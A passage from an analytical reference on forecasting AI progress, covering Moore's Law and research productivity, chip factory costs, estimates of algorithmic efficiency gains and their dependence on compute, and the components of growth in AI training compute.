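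If ε is 0.012, as Yudkowsky guesses, the true β is about 0.21. If ε is 0.5, which would mean a much stronger feedback loop, β is 0.7. In both cases, the difficulty grew faster than the help from computers, so a research staff of constant size would have achieved slower and slower growth. Computers may have contributed a great deal to Moore's Law, but they could not have kept up the pace without more people and money, so the claim that it was self-improvement all along is too strong.

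### How far to trust the estimate

That conclusion depends on whether research effort actually grew and whether that growth affected progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that the second point is hard to show. They found that in many fields, no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than a model with λ = 0, in which effort makes no difference. The problem is acute for Moore's Law because the study assumes constant growth. We would see the same smooth rise in effort and constant growth rate if progress depended only on time. To tell whether effort matters, we would need data from years when the industry suddenly cut or raised its research. Erdil and colleagues therefore classify the ratio of growth rates as a method for rough estimates.

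Even if effort did matter, its measured growth depends on whose research we count. The last column of the table divides 35 per cent by the growth in the previous column.

| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's research, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| All research by specialised firms, with conglomerates and memory makers given less weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
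| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The figure for Intel is misleading because it covers only one company. In 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so the figure reflects Intel's own growth more than the difficulty of making chips.

The most detailed attack on the study comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They show that four assumptions would be enough to reverse its result:

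1. Counting only research on semiconductors reduces the 18-fold rise to 8-fold, as in the table.
2. If half of the remaining research went into solar cells, sensors and other products, the rise is 4-fold.
3. If the ablest people left for software, and the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise at all.
4. If ageing companies became half as good at using ideas, the effective effort fell by half.

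The first assumption is sound, and the second may be. Together they would raise r to about 11. The third is too strong, because dividing by pay already allows for some loss of talent, though Guzey and colleagues reply that differences in pay understate differences in ability. The fourth hardly matters to a forecaster. If large companies get worse at research, the next doubling costs more, whether the cause is the chips or the management. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. If it had, β would be zero, and the argument that computers could not have sustained the trend would fail.

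Other errors go the opposite way. The study leaves out research in neighbouring fields, such as materials science, that also led to better chips. Bloom and colleagues point out that this omission would make semiconductor researchers look more productive than they were. Counting the outside research as an input would make measured effort grow faster and lower r.

Another objection concerns the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if an idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, productivity per researcher would have risen about 64,000-fold. A doubling still takes more research than it used to, which is what matters for Moore's Law, but the choice of unit changes r. Density rises with the square of the reduction in line width, so measuring progress by line width would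 halve r to about 2.5. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) put β at 0.3 when they measure output by the productivity of the semiconductor industry, which gives an r of about 3. Changing the wage figures made little difference.

All these versions of r are above 1, but they range from 2.5 to 11, so the figure of 5 can't be assumed to hold for another technology.

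### What a factory costs

Research spending doesn't include the cost of building chip factories. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the claim that this cost doubles every four years. In 2024 TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, planned to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. Leading-edge factories cost roughly one to two billion dollars in the mid-1990s, so the cost has doubled roughly every seven or eight years rather than every four. The comparison is loose, because factories differ in size and American ones are expensive to build.

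A company can afford such a factory only if it sells many chips. A hypothetical $20 billion factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month and wears out in five years would make 1.8 million wafers, so the building and machines would add about $11,000 to the cost of each. If the factory ran half empty, they would add about $22,000. The need for high sales is the main reason production has become so concentrated. More than 20 companies made chips at the 130 nm generation, around 2001. By the mid-2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were competing at the leading edge.

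Rising factory costs threaten price-performance more directly than they threaten density. If costs double every seven or eight years, a factory will be about three times as expensive in twelve years. In Imec's roadmap, density rises 3.2-fold over about the same period. If the factory's output of wafers doesn't change, each transistor will cost about as much in buildings and machines as it does now.

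### The industry's timetable

Steady growth in spending doesn't explain why the doubling time was so regular. It was regular partly because companies needed a common timetable. A chipmaker can't introduce a new generation alone. It needs lithography machines, coatings, masks and design software made for the same dimensions and ready in the same year. A supplier has no buyers if it is ready two years early and loses its customers if it is late. When everyone expects a new generation on a certain date, each company does best by planning for that date, which makes the expectation come true.

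The trend cannot have begun with companies planning around Moore's forecast. Moore said in an interview that he doubted anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. The early record was also less regular than it looks. His 1975 chart shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that few products from those years had come close to the limit of what was possible.

Competition set the pace of chip development before any official plan did. Around 1980, American companies developing the 64K generation of memory chips tried techniques intended for the next generation and ran late. Japanese companies, whose government had paid 40 per cent of the cost of a joint research programme, enlarged their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Costs fell quickly as production grew, so latecomers had to match low prices while their costs were still high. A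 company could therefore lose by aiming too far ahead as well as by moving too slowly. By the mid-1980s, people in the industry were calling this pace Moore's Law.

In the 1990s, the chip industry began to publish a shared roadmap. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, a new generation of manufacturing equipment had arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. Memory chips held four times as many bits with each generation, which gave rise to the popular version of Moore's Law, with its 18-month doubling. After the roadmap appeared, the interval shortened to about two years. This timing is consistent with the idea that the roadmap's targets helped to speed up the industry, but stronger competition and larger budgets could have had the same effect.

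Publishing a target is not enough to keep density doubling quickly. If it were, imec would not be planning for density to double only every seven years. A target can explain the trend's steadiness if companies adjusted their research spending to meet it, as Yudkowsky thought Intel might have done. In that case, spending grew because progress became harder, and it kept growing only while customers were willing to pay for it.

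### If investment stops growing

Moore's Law relates progress to time. Wright's law relates it to production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. In general form:

unit cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−b)

While production grows exponentially, the two laws can't be told apart. Suppose that cumulative production quadruples every two years and that b is 0.5. Each quadrupling halves the cost, so the cost halves every two years and follows Moore's Law exactly. The forecasts differ only when production departs from its exponential trend.

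The research equation resembles Wright's law, but uses cumulative research instead of cumulative production and r instead of b. The table compares the three when progress has been doubling every two years and investment then stays at its current level instead of growing. The Wright's law entries use the invented numbers above.

| Rule | What stays constant | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
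|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | Nothing that matters to the rule | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Research equation, r = 5 | Research effort per year | 14-fold | 77-fold |
| Wright's law, b = 0.5 | Production per year | 2.8-fold | 3.9-fold |

The research equation gives a gentle slowdown because research effort had been growing by only 7 per cent a year, so the trend loses little when that growth stops. Wright's law gives an abrupt slowdown because production had been growing much faster. If b were 1 and cumulative production had only been doubling every two years, the gain over ten years of flat production would be 4.5-fold. Bloom and colleagues argue that companies have to keep increasing their research effort to hold the technology's growth constant, and that if research grows more slowly, so will the technology. With an r of 5, halving the growth rate of research effort would eventually lengthen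 the doubling time from two years to four.

We can't tell from the past record of chips whether price-performance depends on research, production or simply time, because all three advanced together. Most forecasts nevertheless extrapolate the trend in price-performance over time. They implicitly assume that investment in chips will keep growing as it has, and much of the demand behind that investment now comes from AI data centres. A forecast of AI progress if that spending stalls should therefore lower its estimates of both price-performance and the number of chips developers buy.

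## Algorithmic progress and how it depends on hardware

If investment in chips stalled, AI developers could still make progress by getting the same results from fewer operations. They have done this quickly for more than a decade, but estimates of the pace differ by a factor of 20. Part of the measured gain seems to have come from increases in compute rather than from new ideas.

### The compute needed for a fixed score

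Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute needed to reach the same score at two dates. Suppose a developer needs 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a model to a certain score in January 2022, and another developer needs only 10²¹ FLOP two years later. The requirement has fallen by a factor of eight, which is three halvings, or one every eight months. The yearly factor is the square root of eight, about 2.8. Faster or cheaper chips don't affect the result, because compute is measured here in operations, not hours or dollars.

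Two models with exactly the same score are hard to find, so researchers usually fit an equation to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and started from a known scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

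N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. The group then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, even if the actual model and dataset stay the same size. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of the two quantities add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times T:

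1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight. The group also found a doubling time of about eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic progress halved the compute requirement about three times every two years, the period in which the transistor count doubles once under Moore's Law.

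The equation assumes that algorithms improve steadily with calendar time and that these improvements help small and large models equally. The group also tested versions without the second assumption, and some fitted the data almost as well.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a broader measure of capability. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so the group put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. In their model, a score depends on the difference between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

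capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The group estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a recipe and differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

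This figure is very uncertain because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and an estimate of a factor of 4 per year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and an estimate of a factor of 20. If extra compute does little for capability, then under this equation more of the observed improvement must come from algorithms.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a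 fall of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Initial training, measured by loss | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Recent models | Most capable models, measured by tests | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up, measured by tests | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |

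Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter of February 2026, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore lets developers reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but it doesn't let the leading developer go further with the same amount.

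The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study excluded post-training, which is the work developers do on a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers have since used post-training to teach models to reason at length before they answer, and on some tests this improved results roughly as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought its result was too high because later models are more likely to be tuned to the tests or to have seen the questions.

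Trend lines fitted to only a few models can also be implausibly steep. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

A more basic problem is that developers differ in skill. The 2024 study assumes that all models from the same date had equally good algorithms. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the study attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If small models attract notice only when their methods are unusually good, it overestimates that progress. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

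Anson Ho, who worked on both studies and wrote the newsletter, guesses that the yearly factor is now about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. All the methods show that the requirement has fallen quickly, but a forecast that depends on whether the yearly factor is 3 or 10 has little support.

### Gundlach's attempt to find the innovations

Ho himself finds such rates hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's recipe about a million times more efficient.

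In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that the older estimate implies between 2012 and 2023. Early in that period, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a compressed memory of what came before. Since 2017, developers have moved to the Transformer, which compares the words in a passage directly with one another.

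The group first trained small Transformers, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Combining the gains reported in separate papers can therefore overstate the total considerably.

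Some changes were too hard to test this way, so the group took estimates from other studies. These were a factor of 3 for better training data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and 2 for "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each word. All the changes together, tested and estimated, came to a factor of about 76, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

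The second set of experiments tested whether the gains grow with compute. The group trained LSTMs, Transformers with the components of 2017 and modern Transformers, all at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted the best loss that a given amount of compute C can buy, above an unavoidable 1.9:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

A larger exponent a means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. To match an early Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.33. With ten times more compute, the advantage slightly more than doubles, although neither design has changed. The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the components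 added after 2017 give about the same benefit at every size.

The group found a second change of this kind by calculation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would make the model 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow about tenfold. The two rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute as the total grows.

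Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The last column is calculated from their factors.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of it.

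### Progress without new algorithms

This result undermines the idea that algorithms improve at a steady rate over time. Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer in 2018, changes nothing else, and trains with 4.1 times more compute each year, the average growth for notable models. The developer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year. A study that models progress as a function of time would record this as rapid algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm is no more efficient than the 2018 Transformer.

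Gundlach and colleagues get nearly the same numbers for modern models with mixture of experts, whose efficiency gains are 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM and zero when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Compute grew steadily throughout the period, so it is hard to tell from the record of the leading models whether efficiency rose with time or with compute.

A developer with a small compute budget would have seen much less improvement. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the group estimates a gain of perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law gives. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier edition of the study, whose totals were larger. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute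 had been fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that slower gain came from the Transformer.

The formula for effective compute at the start of this reference multiplies spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency as if they were independent. If efficiency rises with training compute C as C^0.33, doubling C multiplies effective compute by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. A forecaster who expects hardware progress to slow but extends the old trend in algorithms would then overestimate algorithmic progress, and therefore effective compute.

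### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments were tiny by industry standards. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs, and the largest LSTM used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 relies on extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the result over that range. When the group changed the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer by 25 per cent either way, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

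The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the gap, and perhaps the difference in exponents too.

The 88 per cent is a share of only the gain that the group could reconstruct. The 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study is 6.5 times as large, and the two changes explain about 72 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Innovations missing from the reconstruction could account for the difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that accepts most of Gundlach's argument, points to methods that let models handle much longer texts.

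The benefit of mixture of experts may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If so, compute would be even more important, but the claim that only two changes mattered would be weaker.

Epoch AI raises a different objection, which is that models improved considerably in the year before its newsletter even though training compute grew little. Innovations that need more compute can't explain that improvement, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the likelier cause.

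### Better data as a source of progress

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early models learned from largely unsorted web pages. Developers now spend billions of dollars a year filtering text, choosing the mix of sources, and adding material written by experts or other models. Millidge sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more again, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

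Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) tested the two causes separately. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, the newest data alone improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe alone by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. Independent gains would have multiplied to a factor of 44, so the two seem to overlap, as the components did in Gundlach's experiments.

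This study started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the slow progress it measured, 1.57 times a year, supports Gundlach's claim that little has changed at small scale since the Transformer arrived. Its finding that data played a large role is harder to extend to bigger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a huge, mediocre dataset than from repeated passes over a small, excellent one. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve the data.

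Comparing training costs gives a rough check on all these estimates. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, more efficient use of the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8. It presents this only as a plausibility check. On these numbers, the cost halved every nine months, but without the cheaper hardware it would have halved only about once a year.

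### Hanson's puzzle

Long before language models, people noticed that algorithms and hardware tended to improve at similar rates. The economist Robin Hanson called this a coincidence that "cries out for explanation" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He saw no obvious reason why the two should keep pace, since large companies make hardware with tight coordination and huge factories, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another.

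Hanson drew partly on a draft of Katja Grace's 2013 report for MIRI. Grace found that faster hardware accounted for about half of the progress in computer chess over four decades and in Go over three decades. The split was similar in physics simulations, but she had picked them because their software had improved, so they are poor evidence for algorithms in general.

The first three rows of the table show further examples from Hanson's post. The last two come from research that Ho and colleagues review in their 2024 study. The final column compares the growth rates by giving the ratio of the logarithms.

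| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Growth of algorithms ÷ growth of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear equations | 25 years | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 1.5 |
| Motion of many bodies under gravity | 30 years | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | c. 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programming | c. 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 1.3 |

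(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and mixed-integer programming is the harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers.)

In another test, researchers ran 2019 solvers for logic problems on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

Part of the coincidence arises because people tend to choose examples where progress has been fast. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found that only 30 to 43 per cent had outpaced hardware on problems of moderate size. Many had hardly improved. Hanson's question then becomes why algorithms kept pace with hardware in the fields where they did improve.

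Hanson considered four possible common causes. First, both technologies are digital, which makes formal reasoning about them easier, but plenty of digital technologies improve slowly. Second, both use software tools, but those tools play little part in accounts of the two fields. Third, better algorithms might make each generation of chips possible. Hanson had never heard this explanation from the industry. The mask corrections described earlier do fit it, but they added less than two doublings of density.

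He found the fourth explanation the most plausible: better hardware leads to better algorithms. Researchers always have more ideas than they can try, and faster machines let them try more. In a later addition to the post, Hanson suggested that people may also know of better algorithms that only help on larger machines. Suppose one method takes n² steps for a problem of size n and another takes 1,000 × n. At n = 100, the first is ten times faster. At n = 10,000, the second is ten times faster, and at a million it is 1,000 times faster. As computers make larger problems feasible, users switch to the second method and its advantage grows, even if no one invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues describe the same pattern in the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

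Hanson's explanation predicts that algorithmic progress will slow when hardware progress does. Linear programming gives it some support. Its algorithms became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, but only 9 times faster in the two decades after 2001, when hardware contributed a factor of only 20. But the field may instead have used up its best ideas. Mixed-integer programming improved more over those two decades, and many problems that once took more than a day now take a couple of minutes.

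### Rewriting one program for one machine

Programmers can also make software much faster by using existing hardware better. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), by Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT, demonstrated this by multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. A simple Python program took about seven hours. The same program in C, a language closer to the machine's own instructions, was 47 times faster. Using all 18 of the machine's processor cores and arranging the work so that data stayed in fast memory made it about 6,700 times faster than the Python program. Adding instructions that process several numbers at once cut the time to 0.4 seconds, a speedup of more than 60,000 times over the Python program.

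Every version performs the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Counting FLOP would therefore show no algorithmic progress, even though the running time falls from about seven hours to less than a second. Many improvements in AI are of this type. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and energy by reorganising how a Transformer uses memory, without reducing the number of operations.

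Such gains are limited. The fastest program already reached about 40 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak, so perfect code could be at most 2.5 times faster. Forecasters can also easily count these gains twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that buys more chips, but delays between them reduce the share of their capacity it uses from 60 per cent to 40. Its engineers then restore the 60 per cent. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and an analyst multiplies it by the full growth in the number of chips, the analyst overstates the company's progress.

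### Copying an algorithm and finding one

Algorithms spread far more easily than chip technology. After Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, any programmer could build one. A company that learned how TSMC makes its transistors would still need a factory costing about $20 billion. This helps explain why AI developers catch up so quickly, and how the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute. But a copied algorithm helps developers with large computers most. By Gundlach's figures, the same innovations give a small developer a gain of tens of times and a leading developer a gain of thousands of times.

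Finding an algorithm may take much more compute than copying it. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, fixing the flaw in Kaplan's rule hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and Hoffmann's group needed many expensive runs to expose the flaw.

Forethought adds that good ideas become easier to recognise as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 at today's scale, so researchers could hardly miss the advantage. At small scale, a slightly better-tuned LSTM might have hidden it.

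Slower growth in compute would therefore hold back algorithms in two ways. If training compute grew twofold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the gain from a known innovation like the Transformer would grow about 1.25-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. Researchers would also take longer to reach the scale at which the benefits of new innovations become clear. The importance of these effects depends on how closely future progress resembles past progress. Better data and post-training may need less additional compute, though the evidence on both is thin. Larger computers may also make possible algorithms that work quite differently from any tested so far, in which case the historical rate of progress would be a poor guide to the future rate.

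## What the growth of AI training compute is made of

Algorithms have improved partly because developers kept using more compute, so it matters how long compute can keep growing at its recent pace. Developers have increased compute mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer. Faster and cheaper chips account for between a sixth and a third of the growth, depending on how one counts.

The compute that goes into a training run is a product of four factors:

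training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × length of run × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training program uses. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

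Spending × price-performance, the formula from the start of this reference, gives the same total from the buyer's side. Spending rises when a developer uses more chips or trains for longer. Neither formula has a separate term for number format, but switching to shorter numbers raises a chip's peak speed at the same price.

### Four or five times a year

Forecasters quote two growth rates for training compute, 4× and 5× a year. Both come from Epoch AI, but they cover different models and years. Training compute grew by 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024 among "notable" models, a broad group that includes highly cited and widely used models of any size. After a slowdown around 2018, it grew by 4.2× a year for models that ranked among the ten largest at their release. For the ten largest language models, it grew by 5.0× a year from mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of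 other kinds. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, also gives 5× a year for language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

Over six years, growth of 4× a year compounds to about 4,100-fold, and 5× to about 15,600-fold. The 90 per cent interval is 3.6 to 4.9 for the ten largest models of any kind and 3.1 to 7.3 for the ten largest language models, so the data don't firmly establish that the two rates differ. The estimate for models of any kind also leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate since 2018 to 3.3×.

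Comparing individual models doesn't settle whether the rate is 4× or 5× a year either. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year from there would give 1 × 10²⁵ by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and 5× a year would give 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 in just over five years, or 4.3× a year. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and companies may have done larger runs without publishing the figures, but 5× looks more like the upper end of the plausible range than the middle.

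### How fast each factor grows

The table gives recent rates from Epoch AI's various datasets. The rate for number format is a calculation explained below.

| Factor | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5× | Cost of training runs |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | All AI chips sold, 2023–2025 |
| Length of run | 1.4× | Largest language models since 2020 |
| Number format | about 1.2× | Only while developers switch to half as many bits |
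| Utilisation | 1.1× | 22 models |

The rows overlap because spending already includes the length of the run. Spending and price-performance alone give 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the total of 5×.

Epoch AI estimated price-performance by dividing the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. The 90 per cent interval for annual growth runs from 1.36× to 1.66×. Price-performance improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A three-year average that includes one such change of generation is a weak basis for extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) had found slower growth over a longer period, with price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic doubling every 2.1 years for AI chips (1.39× a year) and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general (1.32× a year).

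The 1.49× figure leaves out most of the benefit of shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no improvement. The figure does include profit margins. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. This is partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays little more than the cost of manufacture, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition reduced that margin, price-performance would improve even if the chips stayed the same.

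Developers are slow to adopt shorter number formats for training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format used to train 272 notable models. Each of the two 16-bit formats reached half of new models about three years after its introduction and became the default within five. At that pace, 8-bit training would be standard by about 2028 and 4-bit training later, if developers can keep it stable. If halving the bits doubles the speed and the switch takes four years, speed grows by 2^(1/4), or 1.19×, a year until the switch is complete. The move from 32 to 16 bits brought a larger gain, about eightfold on an average AI chip, because chipmakers also added special circuits for multiplying 16-bit matrices.

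Some developers are ahead of this schedule. According to the technical blog dangkai4u, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers throughout the training of its V3 model and has used 4-bit numbers in training V4. Nvidia has tested 4-bit training on models with eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

Utilisation grows slowly, by between zero and 20 per cent a year according to Epoch AI, and can't exceed 100 per cent. Training runs use between 20 and 70 per cent of peak speed, so a developer who starts at 40 per cent and improves by 10 per cent a year reaches 70 per cent in six years. Much of the lost speed comes from chips waiting for one another. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally describes the usual arrangement, in which each GPU trains on a different part of the data. After every batch, the GPUs have to add up the changes each has calculated for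 the model and send the total to all of them. Nvidia's network switches now do the addition, which halves the traffic.

### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Epoch AI also estimated how fast the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs have grown since 2018 for the ten largest models. The shares in the last column are the logarithm of each factor's growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms, rounded.

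| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, while total compute grew by 4.17× a year. Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model, so each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. When it used only the five largest models, the share of growth attributed to the number of chips rose from 40 to 48 per cent.

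A faster chip can also cost more, so price-performance is the fairer measure of what hardware progress contributes. If compute grows 5× a year and price-performance 1.3×, which is close to the slower of the two long-run rates, the share of hardware is:

ln(1.3) / ln(5) = 0.262 / 1.609 = 16 per cent

The other 84 per cent is growth of 5 / 1.3 = 3.85× a year. Training runs get 1.4× longer each year, which accounts for 21 percentage points of it. The remaining 2.75× a year, or 63 per cent of the total, comes almost entirely from buying or renting more hardware to run at the same time.

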